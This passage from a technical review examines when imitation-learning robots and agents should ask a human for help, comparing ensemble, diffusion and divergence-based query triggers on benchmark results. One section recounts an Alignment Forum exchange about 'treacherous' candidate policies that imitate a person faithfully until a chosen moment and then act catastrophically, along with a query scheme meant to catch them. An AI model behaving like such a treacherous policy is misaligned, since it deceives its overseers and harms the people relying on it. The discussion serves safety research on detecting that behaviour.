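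Judah and colleagues also consider experts whose policy is outside the class. The allowed error then rises to (ε* + ε)T³, where ε* is the lowest error rate the class can guarantee over all the distributions of situations the learner might meet, and ε is now the extra error rate allowed in each round. They note that the large savings are available when ε* is small relative to ε. If the learner treated a free choice in one decision out of 20 as this kind of misfit, ε* would be about 2.5%. Over 100 steps, that alone would raise the bound to 25,000, although the loss cannot exceed 100. Their cart-pole and bicycle experiments do not test this problem, because the experts were hand-written programs.

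Judah and colleagues report that Khardon's 1999 analysis of passive imitation also covered only deterministic policies and left random ones for future work. According to Cohen and colleagues, the analysis behind DAgger did not assume a deterministic policy, but DAgger's main aim was not to keep the number of questions low.

### An exchange about random demonstrators

In February 2021, researchers discussed how much the assumption matters on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2021), presented the imitator from his paper with Hutter and Nanda. The imitator asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. Cohen was concerned about treacherous hypotheses, which are candidate policies that predict the person correctly until some moment and then propose something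 catastrophic. The imitator has to ask for help at that moment, so the discussion turned to how many questions it would need to ask.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the imitator could need to ask an enormous number of questions even if the person is deterministic. Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. At one decision, all the bad hypotheses agree on the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, all but one of the bad hypotheses predict correctly, and the remaining one predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which kind of decision it is facing, so it has to ask at all N. With a million equally likely hypotheses, that is a million questions, compared with about 20 if each answer eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses. Cohen agreed with the conclusion but thought the case unrealistic,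 because in practice a large share of wrong hypotheses would fail at the first observation.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a scheme that limits the damage. She assumed two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, and the treacherous ones together have at most ε. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, her scheme runs as follows:

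1. Discard every hypothesis with a prior probability below δ.
2. At each decision, add up the prior probabilities of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and call the total p₀. Do the same for 1, and call it p₁.
3. If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if p₁ is zero, take action 0. Apply the same test to action 1.
4. Otherwise, ask the person and discard the hypotheses that the answer contradicts.

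The margin of ε protects the imitator because the treacherous hypotheses are too small a group to produce a lead larger than ε, so action 0 would still win without them.

Kosoy counts the questions in two stages. While the surviving hypotheses have much more total probability than ε, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly tied, so each answer removes about half of the total. This stage takes on the order of log(1/ε) questions. After that, only about ε of probability is left, and each question removes at least one hypothesis with a probability of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ questions remain. The total is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or roughly 10 + 1,000 questions if ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million.

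The scheme breaks down if the person acts randomly, a case Kosoy's assumptions exclude. At most a million hypotheses can each have a prior probability of at least one in a million. If the imitator watches the person make 20 choices by tossing a fair coin, each hypothesis has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching them all, so on average fewer than one does. If none does, p₀ and p₁ are both zero and, under a literal reading of the third step, the imitator takes action 0.

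Kosoy thought that removing the assumption of determinism was "mostly just a technical complication". Christiano agreed that she had settled the question for deterministic humans, and he expected the result to extend to random ones, with the number of questions on the order of ε²/δ². With the same numbers, that would be about a million questions instead of a thousand. He gave no derivation. He had in mind treacherous hypotheses that get the person's probabilities slightly wrong instead of predicting one plainly wrong action. No single answer refutes such a hypothesis, and the number of answers needed to detect the error grows with the inverse square of its size.

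Christiano was more worried about the ratio ε/δ itself. He thought there was a significant probability that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make even the deterministic count hopelessly large. Cohen's best guess was that a model of the person takes less information to specify than an effective treacherous model, because the treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program might, for example, generate the longer one that does the predicting.

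Cohen also doubted that the extension to random people would be routine, though he called this only a slightly different intuition. A sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum. If an imitator asks with probability 1/t at step t, it asks about 14 questions on average in the first million steps, but the expected total has no upper limit. If every probability is either 0 or 1, a sequence that tends to zero must eventually be all zeros, so its sum is finite.

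The learner that models a coin-tossing person with two rules and 10% slips is an example of what Cohen described. Its probability of asking at step t falls roughly as 1/√t, but the expected number of questions still grows without limit. The theorem that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved for their own imitator doesn't rule out such growth either, because it bounds the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, not the sum of the probabilities.

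## What do unimodal models and ensembles do when there are two good options?

A learner choosing between "left" and "right" can at worst pick the wrong side, but one choosing a number, such as a steering angle, can also pick something in between. Many imitators use a unimodal model, which can represent only one favoured action with some spread around it. If the person has two good options, the favoured action may fall between them and be one the person never takes.

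Suppose a person steers around a post with −1 (left) or +1 (right), each half the time, and 0 leads straight into the post. A common way to train a policy is to minimise the average squared difference between its action and the person's. For a model that always steers *c*, this average is

½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1.

The error is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 1. Always going left gives an error of 2, so hitting the post scores better than a manoeuvre the person uses half the time. More data only brings the model closer to 0. If the post spans −0.5 to 0.5, the model hits it whenever the person goes right between 25% and 75% of the time.

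Some models also fit the spread. The bell curve that best matches the person's steering has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, which puts its peak at the post. An imitator that drew its actions from this curve would hit the post on 38% of passes. A trigger that fires when the fitted spread exceeds a threshold below 1 will fire on every pass, however many answers the imitator gets, much as an entropy trigger does. The person then steers the robot past the post, but the answers cannot improve the model.

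### When averaging happens

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. A policy trained to predict a single path followed the average of the valid routes, which was not itself valid, and never succeeded. It also never succeeded with a surgical robot that had two valid ways to grasp a piece of tissue. Another policy learned only one of the two grasps and succeeded 85% of the time, so in this task ignoring an option did far less harm than averaging the two.

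A network of limited size may settle on one option instead of averaging the two, as *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) points out. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on squared error with policies that model the whole distribution of actions, using the same network designs for both. The two kinds did about equally well on most of 28 common benchmarks. Pan and colleagues think this is because demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations. The learner rarely sees "left" and "right" from almost the same position, so it can fit both by switching sharply between them. Datres and colleagues estimated between 1.0 and 1.2 options per situation in five simulated benchmarks, so there was little variety to average there either.

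The post example therefore describes a choice that the imitator has seen many times from nearly the same position. An imitator that keeps asking the person what to do at a free choice ends up in this situation, because each answer adds another example there.

### Five models that agree on the post

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Suppose five squared-error models each learn from a separate set of 100 passes around the post. Each model's steering is the average of 100 values of −1 or +1, so it is typically within about 0.1 of zero. With only four passes per model, it would typically be about 0.5 from zero. If the robot asks for help when the models' spread exceeds 0.3, it would often ask after four passes per model. After 100, it would almost never ask and would drive into the post.

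The ensemble's agreement correctly indicates that more data would hardly change its prediction. The error comes from the kind of model, which all five share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty generally overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty when they ignore bias from the kind of model used. At the post, a bell-curve model attributes all the variation to the person, although part of the problem is that the model cannot represent two options.

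### Five good policies that seem to disagree

Better models can make the trigger worse. Suppose the imitator has five policies that have each learned the person's behaviour perfectly, choosing −1 or +1 with equal probability. It draws one action from each and queries if they differ. All five actions match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so the trigger fires on 15 of every 16 visits on average. A larger ensemble makes this worse. With ten perfect policies, the trigger would fire on 511 of every 512 visits.

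The five policies are identical, so drawing five actions from one of them would give the same pattern. The variance across single samples from the policies estimates the total variance, which is 1 here and lies entirely within each policy. To detect real disagreement, the trigger would have to compare the policies' whole distributions of actions.

A single round of samples can't distinguish policies that choose a side at random each time from policies that each settled permanently on a random side. In both cases, all five match with probability 1/16. Repeated sampling would separate the cases, because the settled policies would give the same five answers each time.

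| Models | Typical spread of their actions | What happens at the post |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve, trigger on its fitted spread | 1 | Queries on every pass |
| Five squared-error models, 100 passes each | About 0.1 | Almost never queries, and hits the post |
| Five perfect multimodal policies, one sample each | 0 on 1 visit in 16, otherwise 0.8 or 0.98 | Queries on 15 visits in 16 |

### EnsembleDAgger and its assumption

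*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses an ensemble of networks to decide when an imitator can safely act during training. The imitator acts only if it passes two tests, and otherwise the expert acts. The "doubt rule" requires the variance of the networks' actions to be below one threshold. The "discrepancy rule" requires the squared distance between their average action and the expert's to be below another.

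The doubt rule worked well where the expert had one way of doing things. In a simulated task of balancing a pendulum, Menda and colleagues set both rules to let the imitator act in the same share of situations. The doubt rule let it act near the training data, while the discrepancy rule often let it act in scattered places where it happened to match the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also gave a better trade-off between how well the imitator performed alone and how well it performed together with the expert.

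Menda and colleagues assumed the expert was "primarily unimodal", as was common in imitation learning. Their pendulum expert was a fixed formula. Their HalfCheetah expert acted randomly, and they wrote that networks predicting a bell curve would suit it. They instead used networks that predict a single action, because these were easier to train. The expert did not have two separate good options in either experiment.

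At the post, five squared-error models would pass the doubt rule, but the discrepancy rule would still protect the robot. The expert's action is always about 1 from the ensemble's average, so the expert takes control under any discrepancy threshold clearly below 1. But this check requires the expert's action whenever the imitator passes the doubt rule. That suited Menda and colleagues, who were not trying to minimise queries within an episode. A robot that must decide whether to interrupt someone can use only the doubt rule, and many later methods use only the ensemble's spread.

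New methods still build on EnsembleDAgger, including *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026). Kobayashi writes that EnsembleDAgger's spread threshold is hard to set in advance because nobody knows how much the networks' outputs will differ. *CubeDAgger* adds a training penalty that pushes every network's action to within the threshold of the expert's action. But each policy still uses a single bell curve. If a person sometimes steers −1 and sometimes +1 from the same position, no single action is less than 1 away from both, so the penalty cannot achieve its aim with a threshold below 1.

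### A mixture that treats options as ignorance

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, used a mixture density network, which can represent both ways around the post because it outputs several bell curves, each with its own weight, mean and variance. They used the law of total variance to split the variance in two, calling the average variance within the curves aleatoric and the variance between their means epistemic. But the curves are parts of a single policy, not different guesses about what the person's policy is. A network that has learned the post example perfectly has two narrow curves, at −1 and +1, each with a weight of 1/2. The variance within them is close to 0 and the variance between them is 1. The method therefore labels the variance from a fully learned free choice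 as almost entirely epistemic, even though more data would not reduce it.

Choi and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether a choice between two good options is aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. When it introduces the two kinds of uncertainty, it describes a driver who can pass the car in front on either side as a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Later, they trained the network on data from two different functions, to represent a choice in which both options are fine. They reported low variance within the curves and high variance between them, which is epistemic uncertainty by their own labels. Both variances were high where data were missing, so using the two together might have separated a free choice from missing knowledge, but their trigger used only the variance between the curves.

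The mistake caused few visible problems in their driving test, which placed a simulated car in recorded traffic from a US highway. When the variance was high, the car switched to a cautious rule-based controller instead of asking a person. With this fallback, the car never crashed. Crash rates were 8% for the mixture network alone, 15% for a network with one bell curve and 28% for a network trained on squared error. The car also changed lanes about as often as it did with the mixture network alone, 1.62 times per run against 1.67, so the fallback did not suppress ordinary lane changes.

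The scale of the actions probably explains why. The trigger fired when the logarithm of the variance exceeded −2. If this is a natural logarithm, an even split between steering left and right would set it off only if each heading were more than about 22 degrees from straight ahead. The car's heading differed from its lane's direction by only about 2 degrees on average. In a task with wider turns, or with a person to ask instead of a backup controller, the same trigger could produce endless queries.

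### How Diff-DAgger decides when to ask

In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) set out to build a trigger for experts with several good options. They illustrate the problem with a simulated robot that can reach its goal by going either way around a circle. Across 100 runs, an ensemble's actions varied little along the two paths and a lot in unfamiliar territory, as they should. But they also varied a lot where the paths divide, even though the training data included that point. Each policy could be certain of its own plan there and still differ from the others.

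Diff-DAgger uses a single diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plan of action remains. Different noise can lead to different plans, so the policy can represent both ways around. During training, the network receives a demonstrated plan with noise added and learns to separate the two. The squared error of its answer is called the diffusion loss. Diff-DAgger reuses this loss as a trigger:

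1. It calculates the average loss for every example in the training data and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile, α. If α is 0.99, 99% of the training examples fall below the threshold.
2. At each decision, the policy generates a plan.
3. The algorithm adds fresh noise to copies of this plan and calculates the average loss, using 512 combinations of noise and noise level.
4. If the loss exceeds the threshold at K decisions in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task. K, the "patience", prevents a brief spike from causing a query.
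5. After a set number of takeovers, the policy trains on the enlarged dataset and the threshold is recalculated.

The loss should be low for a plan that resembles what the expert did in that situation, whichever side it takes, so the trigger doesn't need to compare left with right. But free choices still raise the loss, because heavy noise hides whether the original plan went left or right. Even a perfect network therefore has a higher loss in these situations than where the expert has only one option. The threshold accounts for this only if free choices are common enough in the training data. With α at 0.99, choices that made up less than 1% of the data could all have losses above the threshold.

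### The 100-run tests

Lee and colleagues compared Diff-DAgger with two ensemble methods. Ensemble-DAgger used the variance of the actions from five policies, and ThriftyDAgger added an estimate of the risk of failure. Every method used diffusion policies of the same design. For each task, they trained the robot until it succeeded about half the time, let it work alone for 100 runs, and recorded whether each method would have triggered a request for help. An ideal method would trigger a request in every failed run and in no successful run.

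The most informative task was pushing a T-shaped block into position. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). In one version, a single expert rotated the block anticlockwise. In the other, two experts took turns demonstrating, one rotating it clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

| Task | Method | Failing runs with a query | Successful runs without one |
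|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, one expert | Diff-DAgger | 83% | 92% |
| | Ensemble-DAgger | 100% | 11% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 2% |
| Pushing, two experts | Diff-DAgger | 100% | 52% |
| | Ensemble-DAgger | 29% | 90% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 66% |
| Stacking cubes | Diff-DAgger | 88% | 77% |
| | Ensemble-DAgger | 81% | 31% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 95% | 21% |
| Plugging in a charger | Diff-DAgger | 68% | 82% |
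| | Ensemble-DAgger | 22% | 27% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 26% | 31% |

With one pushing expert, Ensemble-DAgger caught every failure but also queried in 89% of the successful runs. With two experts, it queried in only 10% of the successful runs but missed 71% of the failures. The drop in queries is surprising because the circle example suggests that a second option should lead to more of them.

Lee and colleagues think the threshold is the likely reason. Ensemble-DAgger sets it from the variance of the ensemble's actions on the training data. Two experts with opposite habits make this variance high in many familiar situations, which raises the threshold. The variance in an unfamiliar situation may then no longer exceed the threshold.

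The post example shows how abrupt this change can be. Suppose the threshold is the 90th percentile of the spread on the training data, and the spread is at most 0.1 except at free choices. Five perfect policies have a spread of 0.98 at 62.5% of free choices, 0.8 at 31%, and zero at the rest.

- If one training situation in ten is a free choice, only 9.4% of situations have a spread above 0.1. The threshold is then at most 0.1, and the trigger fires on 15 of 16 visits to a free choice.
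- If one situation in five is a free choice, 12.5% of situations have a spread of 0.98, so that becomes the threshold. The trigger never fires at a free choice, and it misses any unfamiliar situation in which the policies differ by less.

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) found a similar loss of sensitivity. The learner received a penalty when an ensemble's variance exceeded a high quantile of its variance on expert data. For one type of learner, the variance often stayed below this threshold, so the learner received a reward almost everywhere. The study did not trace this effect to experts with several options.

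The pushing results do not prove Lee and colleagues' explanation, which they call likely. The version with two experts also had 50 demonstrations instead of 40, and the settings changed for all the methods, with α falling from 0.99 to 0.9 and K rising from 1 to 2. If successive readings were independent, both settings would flag familiar plans at 1% of decisions. But successive readings are probably similar, so the settings for two experts would normally produce more queries. The change in settings therefore probably doesn't explain why Ensemble-DAgger asked for help less often. It may help explain why Diff-DAgger asked more often, as the share of successful runs with needless queries rose from 8% to 48%.

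Ensemble-DAgger also missed 78% of failures at plugging in a charger, where all the demonstrations came from a single planning program. The planner searches for paths partly at random, so its demonstrations may have varied too, but Lee and colleagues did not measure this. At least one of the figures for this task must be wrong, because they report an overall accuracy of 37%, which is higher than the accuracy on both failing runs (22%) and successful runs (27%).

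### Did better questions produce better robots?

Lee and colleagues also used each method to collect demonstrations and retrain, with the same total number of demonstrations per method. The table shows how often the robots then succeeded at the pushing task.

| Method | One expert, exact positions | One expert, camera images | Two experts, exact positions | Two experts, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
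| Behavioural cloning, no queries | 89% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 87% | 81% | 70% | 59% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 85% | 81% | 69% | 68% |
| Diff-DAgger | 96% | 87% | 87% | 79% |

With two experts, both ensemble methods did worse than a robot that asked no questions and learned from ordinary demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suspect missed failures are the reason, because the robot can drift far from any useful situation before the expert takes over. They think a needless query does less harm, since it just produces another ordinary demonstration. That is true when the aim is to make good use of a fixed number of demonstrations, but not when the aim is to save the person's time.

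Diff-DAgger was also faster, because it trained one policy instead of five. In the pushing task with camera images, it cut the average time for a round of training and threshold setting by a factor of 7.8, to 0.54 hours. On a real robot with a skilled human operator, it succeeded at stacking cubes in 80% of attempts and at loading bread into a toaster in 95%, compared with 60% and 80% for behavioural cloning. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts. The researchers did not test the ensemble methods on the real robot, so the tests with people don't show how the triggers compare when a person has two good options.

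Later comparisons suggest that Diff-DAgger's advantage doesn't depend only on handling several options. In *DISEIL*, Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) gave each method 20 extra demonstrations. In the block-pushing task with exact positions, a single trained policy gave the demonstrations, yet Diff-DAgger reached 94%, against 86% for an ensemble trigger and 83% for ThriftyDAgger. Its lead was smaller at opening a door, and it had none at lifting an object. Khanal and colleagues describe most of their experts as clean and consistent, so their study doesn't test free choices.

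Diff-DAgger's advantage almost disappeared when people gave the corrections. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) compared it with ThriftyDAgger on four real tasks, such as stacking blocks and taking bread out of a toaster. After two rounds of corrections, robots trained with Diff-DAgger succeeded in 44 of 80 attempts and those trained with ThriftyDAgger in 42. Both methods often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival trigger, which uses a separate model to estimate progress on the task, and they did not measure how many good options the operators had. They attribute part of the difficulty to thresholds that depend on the current policy, which have to be set again each time training changes the policy.

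## Which warning signals work for policies that can represent several options?

Five policies that had each learned a free choice perfectly still seemed to disagree, because the trigger compared one sampled action from each. A better signal would stay low when a policy has learned that either side is fine and rise when the policy has not learned what the person does. Comparing the policies' whole distributions of actions is one way to get such a signal.

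### Comparing whole distributions

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, tried this with fleets of robots that share a few supervisors, who may do the same task differently. Their policies are energy-based models. A network gives each possible action *a* a number E(a), its energy, and the policy favours actions with low energy:

π(a) = e^(−E(a)) / Z.

Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The network can give both "left" and "right" a low energy, so it can represent both.

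Datta and colleagues train two such policies on different resamplings of the data, then measure the Jeffreys divergence between them:

J = KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)].

The KL divergence is the average evidence that one action drawn from P gives for P against Q. Calculating Z would mean adding up over every possible action, which is impractical. But the two halves of J contain log Z₁ and log Z₂ with opposite signs, so these terms cancel:

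J = (average of E₂ − E₁ over actions from π₁) + (average of E₁ − E₂ over actions from π₂).

At the post, two policies that have learned the same even choice have energies that differ by at most a constant, so J is exactly zero, however few actions the robot samples. If one policy gives "left" a probability of 55% and the other 45%, J is about 0.06 bits. If one gives it 99% and the other 1%, J is about 13 bits. J differs from the information gain, but both are zero when the policies are identical, and for two equally likely candidates the information gain is at most a quarter of J.

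The signal works only if the two policies differ where data are missing. Datta and colleagues expect this because random starting weights and resampling should make the policies differ there. Their own illustration, which averages J over all ten pairs of five hand-drawn energy curves, shows how the signal could fail. The average was lowest far from every dip, where all five curves were flat, so policies can agree perfectly where they have learned nothing.

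To test the signal, Datta and colleagues simulated 100 robot arms stacking cubes. Ten programs acted as supervisors, in four groups that each grasped the cube by different faces. The robots did not learn during the test, so it measured only how well the method directed help. The fleet completed 26.7 stacks on average when the supervisors went to the robots with the highest divergence, and none when a control assigned about the same amount of help at random.

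An ensemble method completed 7.0 stacks, but it used policies that predict a single action, so the difference from 26.7 reflects both the policy and the trigger. A test on four real arms suggests that the policy matters a great deal. Two people pushed a block around an obstacle, and when both routes were equally long, one went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The full method reached the goal 36.3 times per trial, and the ensemble method 7.0 times. An energy-based policy reached the goal 20.3 times without anyone steering it, although people still reset it after collisions.

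The method is also slow. Measuring the divergence for 100 robots took about a second, 340 times as long as measuring an ensemble's spread.

### Entropy of plans, combined with novelty

Some researchers use a single policy and look at the shape of its plans. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that options in robot tasks are usually discrete, such as left or right. A policy that knows what it is doing should therefore produce plans in tight bundles, one for each option. They measure this with action-chunk entropy:

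1. The policy draws between 30 and 256 plans for the same observation. Each plan covers 8 or 16 future steps.
2. For each future step, the algorithm divides the space around the robot's hand into cells of fixed size and finds the share of plans, p, that falls in each cell.
3. It calculates −Σ p log₂ p for each step and adds up the results over the plan.

A trigger based on variance can be more likely to fire when the policy has a free choice than when it is confused. Suppose half the plans pass the post at −1 and half at +1. The variance is 1, and the entropy at that step is 1 bit. If a confused policy instead scatters its plans evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the variance is only 0.08, but the entropy is 3 bits with cells 0.125 wide.

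Entropy still rises when a policy has several valid options. Two equally likely options add 1 bit at every future step where the paths have separated. Römer and colleagues set the alarm threshold from successful runs and can let it vary over time. This can account for a choice that always comes at the same moment, but works less well when the timing is irregular.

Their second signal measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A network g has random, fixed weights. A second network f learns to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs. The novelty score for an observation *o* is the distance between their outputs:

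s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

This distance is small for scenes like those f has trained on and tends to be larger for others. Both networks use the policy's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. The system adds up each score over recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

Römer and colleagues tested the alarm on three simulated tasks and two real ones. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing runs that set it off and the share of successful runs that did not. Novelty alone scored 67%, entropy alone 74%, and the two together 78%. An earlier method that compares successive plans scored 68%. It tends to register uncertainty when the policy is only picking an option.

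Almost all the benefit of combining the signals came from the real tasks. On the simulated ones, the combination was at most one percentage point better than entropy alone. On the real tasks, with 20 test runs each, combining the signals raised the score from 82% to 85% for folding a rope into a pretzel and from 80% to 96% for pushing a chair. Requiring both signals mainly prevented false alarms. With the best-scoring thresholds, the combined alarm caught 91% of failures and went off in 35% of successful runs. An alarm that needed only one of the signals caught every failure but went off in 95% of successful runs.

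So even the combined alarm went off in about a third of the runs that were going well. The researchers also chose the settings for each method that did best across these same tasks, so the scores may be lower on other tasks.

### Reading uncertainty from the denoising process

He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, get a signal from a diffusion policy without training anything else. The algorithm picks sample positions around the robot's hand and runs the policy's noise-removal network on each. The network returns an arrow that points towards where the policy wants the hand to go next. The algorithm fits mixtures of bell curves to these arrows, keeps the one that fits best, and calculates

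uncertainty = D + αV.

V is the average variance within the curves, and α is a constant. D measures how much the curves' mean directions differ. It is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of curves, where θ is the angle between their mean directions. For two curves, D is 0 if their mean directions are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

A perfectly learned choice between opposite directions therefore raises the uncertainty, as He and colleagues intended. In one of their tests, a robot had to open one of three drawers. The training data showed each drawer equally often but contained no clue about which one the person wanted. Without the trigger, the robot opened the bottom drawer in 85 of 100 runs, the middle one in 15 and the top one in none. With it, the robot asked for help when it had to choose. The person steered it towards the right drawer for a few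 steps, and it finished alone.

The table shows how many steps of help each method needed for every run to succeed.

| Method | Lifting unfamiliar objects | Stacking cups | Opening the right drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 16.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Diff-DAgger | 30.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.5 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| HULA-offline (estimates how much the outcome could vary) | 55.7 | 54.0 | 21.7 |
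| Average length of a full run | 76.6 | 147.8 | 114.8 |

The comparison with Diff-DAgger is the most informative because Diff-DAgger also uses a diffusion policy. ThriftyDAgger's robot made some of its requests for help because it was less capable on its own.

The three tasks need help for different reasons. The objects were new to the robot, the cameras could not show whether the cups were aligned, and nothing in the data indicated the right drawer. He et al. acknowledge that their signal does not distinguish between these problems. The difference matters if the robot is supposed to learn from the answers. On a real robot, training on 80 examples from its own requests raised the success rate at lifting new objects from 16% to 63%, compared with 31% after training on 132 examples from complete demonstrations. At the drawers, the robot can learn from an answer what the person wants now, but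 if the wanted drawer changes from day to day without a visible clue, it will have to keep asking. It would also ask someone who doesn't care which drawer it opens.

### Learning when to ask from labelled failures

A robot can also learn from experience which kinds of uncertainty lead to trouble. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, did this with a vision-language-action model that writes its movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model writes words. For each token, they record four numbers:

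- the entropy of the model's prediction
- the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen token
- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, K / Σ(αₖ + 1), where αₖ measures the evidence for each of the K highest-scoring tokens.

The last estimate comes from the scores of a single network, so it does not compare candidate policies.

A small network takes these numbers for a whole step and produces a help score r between 0 and 1. Karli and colleagues label each step y = 1 if the robot's action does not advance the task and y = 0 if it does. Training minimises −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A version that needs fewer labels uses only the outcome of each run.

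In 160 runs of familiar kitchen tasks, the version of the trained network with step labels classified 88.7% of steps correctly. An entropy threshold, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, classified 48.4% correctly. It caught slightly more of those steps than the network did (82% against 78%), but about two-thirds of its alarms were false, compared with a fifth of the network's. The reported error rates imply that about 27% of steps needed help, so a robot that never asked for help would have been right on about 73% of steps, far more than with the entropy threshold.

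The trained network was less reliable when objects were new or in new places. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, and it detected only 43% of the steps that needed help. A system that never asked for help would have been about 57% accurate on the same scenes. When training included some of these altered scenes, accuracy on the combined data was 80.2%.

Training on labels should teach the network to ignore uncertainty that comes from a free choice, where the tokens are hard to predict but the robot succeeds either way. Karli and colleagues did not test this directly. The network learns only what the labels record, so if either option advances the task, the labels won't teach it to ask which one a particular person prefers.

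### Ignorance, unfamiliarity and failure

The signals measure different things, and a household robot shows where they diverge. Suppose it puts mugs in one of two cupboards and has learned from residents who used each cupboard half the time. Plates always go in the same rack. Consider four situations:

- **The old residents.** They still use either cupboard, so another answer teaches the robot nothing.
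- **A new resident.** She always uses the same cupboard, but the robot has not seen which. The kitchen is familiar and a mug fits in either cupboard, so nothing will go wrong. One answer would settle her preference.
- **A new tablecloth.** The scene looks unfamiliar, but the plate still goes in the rack and the robot can still put it there.
- **A wet plate.** The scene looks familiar and the robot knows where the plate goes, but it often drops it.

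The table shows the response each formula implies, assuming the policies have learned the old residents' habits perfectly and do not receive the person's identity as input.

| Situation | Jeffreys divergence | Entropy and novelty together | Denoising arrows | Network trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old residents, mug | No request | No request | Request | No request |
| New resident, mug | No request | No request | Request | No request |
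| New tablecloth, plate | Depends on whether the policies diverge | No request if the plans stay tight | No request if the arrows still agree | Uncertain, since it is less accurate in new scenes |
| Wet plate | No request | No request | No request | Request if past drops left a pattern in the tokens |

None of the four signals separates the first two situations. Three would not prompt the robot to ask the new resident, and the fourth would make it ask the old residents as well. All four fail because the policies treat the new resident as one of the old ones, for whom an even split is correct. Information gain would pick out the new resident, as it did the new obstacle, if the learner treated each cupboard as a separate candidate rule, but for that it would need information that someone new had arrived.

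### How much does a trigger gain over asking at random?

Khanal and colleagues compared five DAgger-style triggers, including EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. The other two were SafeDAgger, which predicts when the robot is about to depart from what the expert would do, and DropoutDAgger, which measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network switch off at random. As a control, they had the expert correct one randomly chosen failure in each round. The table shows success rates on the three tasks that included the control, after 20 extra demonstrations.

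| Task | Before | Random failure | Weakest trigger | Strongest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, images | 47.0% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| Block pushing, exact positions | 46.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 94.1% |
| Opening a door, images | 43.1% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |

In grid navigation, where Diff-DAgger did not apply, random choice did at least as well as the other four triggers. Diff-DAgger was again the strongest trigger in both robot tasks. It beat random choice by 11.8 points in block pushing, the only lead that was clearly large compared with the variation between training runs. Random choice achieved about 75% of the best trigger's improvement in block pushing and 90% in door opening. Most of the benefit therefore came from receiving 20 more demonstrations that addressed failures, whichever rule selected them.

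The control is stronger than asking at random moments because it draws only from failed runs. A robot that asked at random would also ask during runs that were going well, and it would probably learn less from each demonstration.

The choice of which failures to correct also mattered. When Khanal and colleagues always picked the failure with the highest loss, the robot reached 92.0% at block pushing and 81.8% at opening the door. When they grouped similar failures and spread the demonstrations across the groups, it reached 96.1% and 88.6%. Always choosing the failure with the strongest warning can use several demonstrations to correct much the same mistake.

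Random help did far worse in Datta and colleagues' cube-stacking test, but that test counted tasks that robots completed with assistance, while Khanal and colleagues scored robots working alone after retraining. A trigger may therefore be more useful for rescuing a robot in difficulty than for choosing what it learns from.

Neither study tested random querying with a demonstrator who chose freely between options in the same situation. With such a demonstrator, a poor trigger could do much worse than random querying. In the earlier example of a job with 20 situations, the entropy trigger ended up making 97% of its queries at the one free choice, whereas random querying would make 5% of its queries there.

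## How much does one action reveal when the person is highly random?

Even when a trigger makes the learner query the person in the right situations, the learner may need many answers there, because the more random the person is, the less each answer helps to distinguish between slightly different accounts of their behaviour.

### The evidence in one action

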